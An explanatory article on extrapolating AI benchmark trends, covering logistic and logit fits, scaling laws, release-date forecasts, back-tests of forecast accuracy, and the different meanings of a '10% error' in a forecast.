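# Extrapolating AI benchmark trends, and what a 10% error in the forecast would mean

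## What does a benchmark forecast claim, and what can a 10% error mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is the percentage of those tasks it gets right. Benchmark extrapolation forecasts progress in AI by fitting a curve to the scores of past systems and extending it to systems that nobody has built yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list trend extrapolation as one of four main quantitative methods, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted this RAND review and human researchers checked it. The review lists as a strength that trend extrapolation starts from observable data. Its main criticism is that the method assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough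 or a plateau.

### Benchmarks, scores and saturation

BIG-Bench Hard is a reasoning benchmark made up of a selection of the harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language problems. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, put human-level performance on BIG-Bench at 80%. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best FrontierMath score was 2% when the website AI Digest first asked people to forecast it, 24% soon afterwards with OpenAI's model o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025.

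The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It has 500 tasks, each built from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the project's code and the report, and must edit the code to fix the problem. Some hidden tests, which failed before the original programmers' repair, check that the edit fixes the problem. Others check that it hasn't broken anything that already worked. The system earns credit for a task only if every test passes. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024.

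That figure measures GPT-4o together with its harness, the software that provides a model's tools, memory handling, prompts and limits during a test. The harness can affect a score more than a new generation of models does. OpenAI noted that, on a smaller version of the same benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

Most benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, is a typical example. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and that several leading models scored above 86% by 2024. Scores have since passed 90%, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an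 MMLU score. Developers can also have other reasons for leaving out a benchmark, such as cost.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of benchmark saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead on it. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the standard error of that gap, and saturation counts as high when the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The index doesn't measure how close scores are to the highest attainable score, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

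The two are hard to tell apart on SWE-bench Verified. Its best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The leading models had also been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

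### The four parts of an extrapolation

A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend has to choose a quantity to measure, a variable to plot it against, a curve, and a threshold whose crossing the forecast predicts. For one of its predictions, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, plotted against model release date, with a threshold of 90%. It   predicts a rating of general ability from the release date, then predicts the success rate from that rating with an S-curve, which rises slowly from a floor, then steeply, then flattens below a ceiling.

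Pimpale and colleagues use a model's release date as a stand-in for the causes of its performance, because methods have improved and training runs have grown over time. The usual alternative is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Compute affects performance more directly, but developers of leading models seldom publish it any more. The threshold is also a matter of judgement, and could be human level, near-perfection, or the point at which some use of the system becomes practical.

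We can use the finished curve to predict either the score on a given date or the date a given score will be reached. A small error in one can correspond to a large error in the other, particularly where the curve is flat.

### The logistic curve and the logit

A straight line cannot describe a benchmark score for long. Suppose the best score rose from 40% to 60% in a year. The line through those two points reaches 80% a year later, 100% the year after, and then 120%, which is impossible. It also soon falls below zero when extended backwards. Another reason for the trend to bend is that tasks differ in difficulty. Once systems solve the easy and middling ones, they can improve only by solving the hard ones.

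Forecasters therefore mostly use the logistic curve, the standard S-curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here p is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, x is the date or the logarithm of training compute, m is the midpoint, at which the score is 50%, and k sets the steepness. When x is far below m, the exponential term is very large and p is close to 0, and when x is far above m, the term is close to 0 and p is close to 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same curve with a model's capability in place of x and the benchmark's difficulty in place of m. In that version, the steepness reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes systems from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

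The logit undoes the bend:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(x − m)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0; 80% has odds of 4 and a logit of 1.39; 90% has odds of 9 and a logit of 2.20. The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so a forecaster can convert every score to its logit, fit a line, extend it, and convert the result back to a percentage. In the example above, the rise from 40% to 60% multiplied the odds by 2.25. If the odds grow by the same factor each following year, the score rises to 77%, then 88%, then 94%, but never reaches 100%. The yearly gain falls from 20 points to 6 over this period, even though progress on the logit scale is steady.

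The formula takes the floor as 0% and the ceiling as 100%, and Ho and colleagues point out that neither need be right. Blind guessing on questions with four options scores 25%, and faulty tasks can hold the best possible system below full marks. With a floor f and a ceiling c the curve becomes

p = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

and the straight line appears only after the forecaster rescales the scores to the range between f and c.

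The ceiling is the troublesome number. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a study of S-curves in many fields, explain that early data carry much information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. Benchmark forecasters have an advantage over people who forecast epidemics or oil production, since a percentage cannot exceed 100. Faulty tasks take part of the advantage away. The flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit come to about 82, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, which would put the ceiling for an honest solver near 84%. Epoch AI had cited analyses with an error rate of 5 to 10%, hence a ceiling of 90 to 95%. A forecast that systems will cross 90% makes sense under the second estimate and hardly any under the first. (Even 84% is not a hard limit: GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought nearly impossible, apparently with the help of what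 it had seen in training.)

### Four readings of "10% wrong"

Suppose the best system scores 50% on a benchmark today, and a forecaster expects the best score to be 80% in two years. Expressed as odds, the score would double each year, from 1 to 2 to 4. If someone later says the forecast was 10% too high, they could mean at least four different things.

A 10% error may mean ten percentage points or ten per cent of the forecast score. If the forecast is 80%, a result ten points low is 70%, and a result ten per cent low is 72%. The two readings differ more when the forecast is lower. For example, if the forecast is 20%, ten points low is 10% and ten per cent low is 18%.

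Counting failures makes the ten-point miss look larger. If a system forecast to score 80% scores 70%, it fails 30 tasks in a hundred instead of 20, which is 50% more errors than forecast. A score of 90% would halve the errors. A ten-point miss is also realistic. Epoch AI found an average error of 6 points when projecting across a tenfold increase in compute, and the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey missed by about 10 points on average over the four benchmarks scored in per cent.

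Someone who studies trends may instead mean 10% of the growth rate. The forecaster expected the logit to rise by 0.69 a year. If it rises by 0.62 a year, the score after two years is just under 78%, a little over two points below the forecast. Growth would have to be 39% slower than forecast for the score to be 70%. Two people who say "10% error" about the same benchmark can therefore mean errors that differ in size by a factor of four.

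For quantities without a ceiling, forecasters usually express the growth rate as a doubling time. The main example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A doubling time 10% longer than forecast means growth is 9% slower, while growth 10% slower than forecast means the doubling time is 11% longer. The difference is small, but a careful forecast states whether the 10% error is in the doubling time or the growth rate.

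In the fourth reading, the error is 10% of the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecaster expects models to score 80% on a benchmark in 24 months, and they reach that score after 26.4. The percentage depends on how far ahead the forecast was made. A delay of 2.4 months is a 10% error in a two-year forecast but a 40% error in a six-month forecast. In a ten-year forecast, a 10% error is one year.

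### Level, rate and shape errors

Under any of these readings, the curve could be wrong in its level, its rate or its shape. On the logit scale the forecast is a straight line. A level error means the forecast is wrong about where the trend stands now, so the line has the right slope but the wrong height. A rate error means it is wrong about how fast the trend rises, so the slope is wrong. A shape error means progress follows a different kind of curve. The table gives an example of each for the benchmark that stands at 50%.

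| | Today | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: odds double every year | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| Level error: the true score today is 40% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| Rate error: growth is 10% slower | 50% | 65% | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Shape error: the ceiling is 80%, not 100% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 78% | 79% |

It is easy to make an error about the present level. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple harness, while the best public harness known to use that model reached 62.2%. Anyone who predicts the scores of the best-equipped systems from the lower figure has a level error from the start. In the table, the forecast that starts too high predicts every score seven months too early. The gap in points shrinks from ten to three because both curves flatten towards the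 same ceiling.

The error in the growth rate starts at zero and grows with time on the logit scale. In percentage points it never exceeds two or three here, again because of the ceiling, so a mistaken growth rate can go unnoticed on a benchmark near saturation. The time horizon has no such ceiling, so the gap between forecast and outcome keeps widening for as long as the trend lasts.

With the shape error, the forecast agrees with the true curve today and after one year. At two years it is five points too high, which is less than the level error at the same date. Yet the true curve never reaches 80%, although the forecast predicts that it will. A trend can also bend upwards where the forecaster drew a straight line. The same difficulty affects the exponential curve in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the testing organisation METR introduced its time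 horizon. The paper reports that the exponential fits the data very well, but adds that the early part of a levelling-off logistic looks very similar, and that without signs of levelling off in the data it is essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau will come.

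## How are scores projected from training compute?

A developer can predict a language model's loss quite accurately before training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next.

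Forecasters usually project a benchmark score from training compute in two steps. First, they fit a formula, called a scaling law, to earlier training runs and use it to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. Then they use an S-curve to convert the predicted loss into a score.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden projected benchmark scores from the results that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller models. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens, which was far more text than suited the small models. This made them unusually good for their size, so a curve of score against size would have underestimated the gains from larger models. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each so that 0 meant random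 guessing and 1 meant the best attainable result, and took the average. Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose very fast.

He extended the trends with both straight lines and S-curves, and preferred the S-curves as a middle guess. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that they would take 100,000 to a million times more compute if developers only scaled up the same kind of model. The range is wide because, he explained, one can rarely tell from noisy data where an S-curve will bend without many points beyond the bend.

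Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graph in 2022, and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023. He found GPT-4 results for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. It did better than predicted on one, worse on two and as predicted on the last, and its average was on the trend. He would have expected it to beat the trend, since training methods had improved. PaLM-2 was harder to judge because Google had not published its size. Finnveden relied on a press leak, which left its training compute uncertain, between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model was slightly above the trend at the low figure and slightly below it at the high one.

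By then he estimated that an average score of 90% would take about 10 times as much compute, and 95% about 1,000 times as much. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore take about a hundredfold increase, or nearly three years if compute grows fivefold a year.

### From compute to loss

For the 2023 version, Finnveden also switched to a newer scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind had published with their model Chinchilla. It described how to reach a lower loss with the same compute, so his forecast moved forward before he had added any new results. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from the same general form:

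L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

The Chinchilla constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model with 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.92. Ten times as much compute can train a model with 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and the loss falls to 1.85.

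A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.07. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of their two main test models to within 0.7%, but 0.7% of a loss of 1.85 is 0.013, about a fifth of that drop. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in score, so the second step, converting loss to score, magnifies errors from the first step, predicting the loss.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the two-step method and predict scores directly from compute, without using the loss. They fit −ln(p) = A/C^α, where p is the score, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Using their smaller models, they predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was two points,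 and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. But they trained every model themselves with the same recipe, and someone comparing models from rival companies can't control how those models were trained.

### Owen's back-test

David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI covered 11 architectures and 36 model sizes from many developers, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then expressed it as "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of size and data. He set aside the results of the larger models, fitted S-curves to the rest, and compared the predictions with the results he had set aside. The average error was six points for a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year. Errors grew as he projected further.

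Those six points apply to whole benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard. Individual tasks within BIG-Bench were harder to predict. Over half had errors below 10% (apparently ten points of score, since the study reports absolute errors), but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had far larger errors. The curves still did clearly better than guessing each task's average.

Owen also forecast future performance. He expected models to pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench Hard at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, and gave them a roughly 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is 8.3 times the first, a gap of 1.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a 10% error in the compute figure would move the expected date by only three weeks.

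The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on benchmarks including BIG-Bench Hard, closed in March 2025. Researchers still use BIG-Bench Hard for such models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models can reach 70% on it with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten points below the human level, with a sixtieth of the compute in Owen's forecast, although the two studies may not score the benchmark in the same way.

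### Why averages are easier to predict

Gadre and colleagues compared how accurately they could predict average scores and scores on single tasks. They trained 104 models and used the smaller ones to predict how often a model with 6.9 billion parameters would answer wrongly. Training that model took 20 times more compute than training all the models used for the prediction combined. Averaged over 17 tasks, the predicted share of wrong answers was within 0.05% of the true share. On single tasks, the prediction missed by between 5% and 26% of the true share. With two other sets of training data, it missed by around 80% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts.

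Averaging helps because some tasks turn out better than predicted and others worse. If 17 tasks had independent errors of the same size, the error of their average would be about a quarter as large. The improvement here is much greater than that, so the 0.05% error was probably lucky. For the other two sets of training data, the error of the average was 0.14% and 2.94%. Leaving the largest model out of the fit also raised the error from 0.05% to 10.64%, which is about five percentage points for a model that gets half its answers wrong.

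An average score also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. GPT-3's arithmetic category contained ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in the average category, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic made the overall average appear to accelerate. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared.

Averaging doesn't help when every model is still guessing on a benchmark. Suppose a test has 200 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Chance alone typically moves a score by about three points. Two models that score 26% and 28% may therefore be equally bad, but after rescaling for guessing, their logits differ by 1.13. The logits for 50% and 52% differ by only 0.12. The slope of a curve fitted to scores near chance therefore reflects mostly noise. Krajewski and colleagues left out every result less than five points above chance. Gadre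 and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because at least one fairly small model had scored ten points above chance on each. Owen also found that he could predict a steep rise only after models had made some progress.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The floor would matter less if scores always rose from it gradually. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once size or compute crosses a threshold. If such jumps are common, a forecaster who sees only the smaller models has no warning of them.

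Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. The score barely moves at first and then jumps, even though the model improves at an even pace. The jump disappears with a smoother measure, such as the probability of each token.

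This explains some of the jumps but probably not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored two multiple-choice exams with smooth measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition from different random starting conditions fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, with some having learned the skill and others not. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks with jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

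The benchmarks people care about, such as SWE-bench Verified, mostly give credit only for complete success. Whichever side is right, a forecaster who uses a smooth measure for early warning still has to convert it back into a score, and the conversion can magnify errors. In the ten-token example, predicting a per-token accuracy of p = 90% when the truth is 88% gives a score of 35% instead of 28%, so a two-point error becomes a seven-point error.

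### How often does the method work?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

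The relationship also changed with seemingly minor details. To compare two sets of training data, researchers measure each model's loss on a third set of text. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web pages, a different training set looked better on one reading-comprehension task. On a test of common sense, one research group found a clean trend, while another found a rise followed by a fall.

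The 39% figure is a reason for caution about forecasts for single tasks, but it doesn't mean that 61% of benchmark forecasts fail. The models were small and scored close to chance on many of the tasks. Lourie and colleagues also counted S-shaped improvement as irregular because they considered it hard to extrapolate, whereas Owen's method assumes that improvement is S-shaped.

One way to deal with irregular tasks is to replace compute with a better measure of how capable a model is. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected the results of 77 published models on eight standard benchmarks. The scores rise and fall together so closely that three weighted sums of them account for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first sum alone for nearly 80%. Within each family of models, that first sum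 rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families get much more from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore fitted an S-curve from the three sums to the score they wanted to predict. (Capability indices, which come up again with release dates, rest on a similar idea.)

They tried this on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, fitting the curve to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. The typical (root-mean-square) error ranged from 11 to 35 points with compute as the predictor, and from 6 to 11 with the three sums. With so many models on the graph, the jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves. The researchers published their curves in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer models, with good results. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's success rate on one collection of agent tasks to within about six points,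 even though OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's compute.

This is strong evidence that scores on difficult tasks are related to scores on easier ones. It is incomplete as a forecast because it uses the new model's own benchmark results as the predictor. Before the model exists, a forecaster must first predict those results.

The other response is to assume no particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. The network uses a model's scores from the first 20% of its training, along with the model's probabilities for individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves used the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible model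 and the task's own past scores. The network's 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

Those are good results for a developer deciding whether to continue a training run. They cover small open models and classification tasks, and the network predicts the rest of a run that has already begun. Owen's figure of six points remains more relevant for forecasting a model two generations ahead.

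### Undisclosed compute and training for reasoning

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most leading models, and these estimates can be rough, which makes a forecast uncertain even before the forecaster fits a curve. For PaLM-2, the top of the estimated range was 3.6 times the bottom. At fivefold growth in compute a year, that gap is more than nine months of growth.

A second difficulty is that developers now do much more post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions and reason through problems. Zhang and colleagues studied its effect using about 7,000 versions of models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, then checked whether about 2% of the next period's models exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, the share was within two percentage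 points of 2%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept getting higher scores from the same pre-training compute, so the score that only 2% exceed kept rising.

The effect of post-training differed in the same way. Before any post-training, models were already close to the limit on a test of broad knowledge but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Pre-training compute therefore predicts what a model knows much better than how well it can reason, which it predicts poorly, and the most closely watched benchmarks today test reasoning. Even the stable results are weaker support for extrapolation than they look, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only at amounts of compute that both had reached.

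Reasoning models also use more compute while answering. Krajewski and colleagues found that success on programming tasks rises predictably with the number of attempts a model is allowed, and that extra attempts help more when the model has had more training. A score can therefore depend on both training compute and the compute used during the test, but a curve drawn against training compute leaves out the latter. Ruan and colleagues say their method does not yet cover heavy use of compute at answering time. Outsiders often know neither quantity for leading models, but they always know the release date.

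## How are scores projected from release dates?

A model's release date is a proxy for the factors that affect its performance, such as spending on training runs, the amount and quality of data, and methods that get more out of the same compute. Extending a curve of scores against release dates assumes that these factors together will keep growing as before. Pimpale and colleagues only "speculate" that the date is a good overall measure of compute and better methods, especially for leading models.

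Release date is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks, the typical error was 14.6 points using release date and 10.2 using training compute. Forecasters therefore usually fit date curves only to frontier models, those that beat every earlier model when they came out.

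### A two-point fit on SWE-bench Verified

The simplest date forecast uses two scores. The highest known score on SWE-bench Verified was 33.2% in August 2024, from GPT-4o, and 71.7% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. A straight line through these scores reaches 100% in March 2025. On a logistic curve, the odds (solved tasks divided by unsolved tasks) grow by a constant factor in each period. They rose from 0.50 to 2.53 in these four months, a factor of 5.1. At that rate, they reach 336 in December 2025, which is a score of 99.7%.

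According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was 19 points too high. The error in the growth rate was far larger, since the logit rose by 0.5 over the year instead of the projected 4.9. The forecast curve had passed 80.9% within six weeks of o3's announcement.

A logistic curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show how wrong the forecast may be. Everything that differed between the two tests, including the harness, also counts as progress over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score differed by 29 points between a simple harness and the best public one, three quarters of the rise on which the forecast is based.

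The forecast also depends heavily on which second point is used. Just before o3, the best score was 55%. The table shows the forecast for December 2025 from each second point, under three assumptions about the highest attainable score.

| Assumed ceiling | Using o3's 71.7% | Using the earlier 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 87.1% |
| 84% | 84.0% | 82.2% |

With o3 included, the growth is so fast that the forecast practically equals the ceiling, which is itself the forecaster's guess about how many tasks are faulty. An 84% ceiling comes closest to the true result, but it rests on an audit that OpenAI published in 2026, so nobody could have used it at the time. Epoch AI's runs suggested a slightly higher ceiling, since at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks.

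Later scores went above all of these limits except 100%. A review of Claude Fable 5 by the website CodingFleet lists successive Claude results of 80.9%, 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9%, all reported by the developer. Leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so the last score may be weak evidence of how well they solve new ones. Still, the 84% ceiling, which gave a good forecast for 2025, would have given one that was too low for 2026.

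### Predicting a general rating first

Forecasters can rely less on two or three scores by predicting general ability first and the benchmark score second. Pimpale and colleagues compared this two-step approach with direct curves, using two measures of general ability. One, PC-1, corresponds to the first of Ruan and colleagues' weighted sums of benchmark scores. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same question. As in chess, a model's rating rises when it beats a highly rated opponent.

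The two-step version first fits a straight line to the ratings of frontier models over time. A rating has no ceiling, so it can keep rising in a straight line after a benchmark has saturated. The second step fits an S-curve from rating to benchmark score, using all available models because a model's rating should relate to its score in the same way whether or not it set a record.

With training compute or the date as the starting point, and with Elo, PC-1 or nothing in between, there were six methods to compare. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

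| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For frontier models, release date predicted scores about as well as compute on the direct route and better on both indirect routes. These differences are small for a test that relies on so few record-setting models, and some of the test periods were only two months long. The back-test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be, and their error would probably be larger than eight or nine points.

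The researchers used the Elo method for their actual forecasts, although PC-1 had done slightly better, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating and many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. However, an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool, so a forecast rating for 2026 describes how a future model would do against the models of early 2025.

### The forecasts for January 2026

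Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in early 2025 for three benchmarks of agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions; and RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code the system starts with and 1 is that of human experts, so a system that outperforms the experts scores above 1.

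For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for their own simple harness and another for the best public harnesses. They predicted that the simple harness would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench by January 2026. Epoch AI recorded the best results at the end of 2025, which can only be compared with the forecasts for the best harnesses, shown below. For RE-Bench, they made a single forecast based on scores from METR, which had made little effort to get the most out of the models.

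| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench forecast was six points too high, a third of the two-point fit's error. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. The Cybench score had been 35% about a year earlier, and on the logit scale it rose 1.7 times as much as the forecast implied. The RE-Bench result was 55% above the forecast, but it covers only the five of seven tasks that Gemini 3 Pro attempted.

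Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through larger pre-training runs, while OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model could gain a great deal by reasoning at length before answering. They also noted that far fewer people had built good harnesses for Cybench than for SWE-bench, which left more room for improvement. Both warnings are consistent with the two forecasts that were too low. The forecast that was too high was for the benchmark closest to its ceiling, and their curve assumed a ceiling of 100%.

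They also forecast when systems would reach a fixed score, and resampled their data 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. If CodingFleet's figures are right, that was a good forecast. They expected systems to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than it happened. The interval for that forecast, August 2025 to May 2033, contained the true date, but it was wide enough to contain almost any date that people were seriously discussing.

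All the intervals stretched further into the future than towards the present, as one would expect when the growth rate is uncertain. If progress is half as fast as expected, a two-year wait grows by two years, but if it is twice as fast, the wait shrinks by only one year.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues built a general scale from benchmark scores instead of Elo ratings, which depend on what voters like. A single benchmark can't serve as that scale for long because, as Epoch AI explains, it only separates models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. But if one group of models has been scored on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another group on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark can be used to put all three on the same scale.

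The scale uses the logistic curve introduced earlier, with slope × (capability − difficulty) as the logit of the score. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. Ho and colleagues chose the values whose predicted scores came closest to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily with time.

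The scores alone do not determine the units. The predictions stay the same if we double every slope and halve every capability and difficulty, or if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0 by convention. WinoGrande is a test of common sense in which a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to.

One unit of capability is then the gain that multiplies a model's odds on WinoGrande by 2.7. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so the curve gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The same difference in capability can produce a much larger gap in scores on a harder, steeper benchmark. On an imaginary one with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.65, the two models would score 1.5% and 50%.

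Giving each model a single number for general capability is a simplification, because models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a picture was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The typical error for a single score was about ten points. So even with a perfect forecast of a future model's general capability, the predicted score on a particular benchmark could easily be ten points off.

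The exact shape of the curve is also less certain than the formula suggests. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted as well as the S-curve. They also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most scores on them are still near the minimum.

### The trend in capability

The capability of frontier models since 2023 has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year's growth is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years, which adds 1.65 units and leads to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. (GPT-5's 2.65 plus 1.65 is only 4.3, and one of their captions gives the increase as 1.8. The discrepancy is worth about three months of growth.)

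An error of 10% in this growth rate would not be surprising, because the interval runs from 18% below the estimate to 22% above it. A gain of 1.65 units, which takes three years at the estimated rate, would take 3.7 years at the low end of the interval and 2.5 years at the high end.

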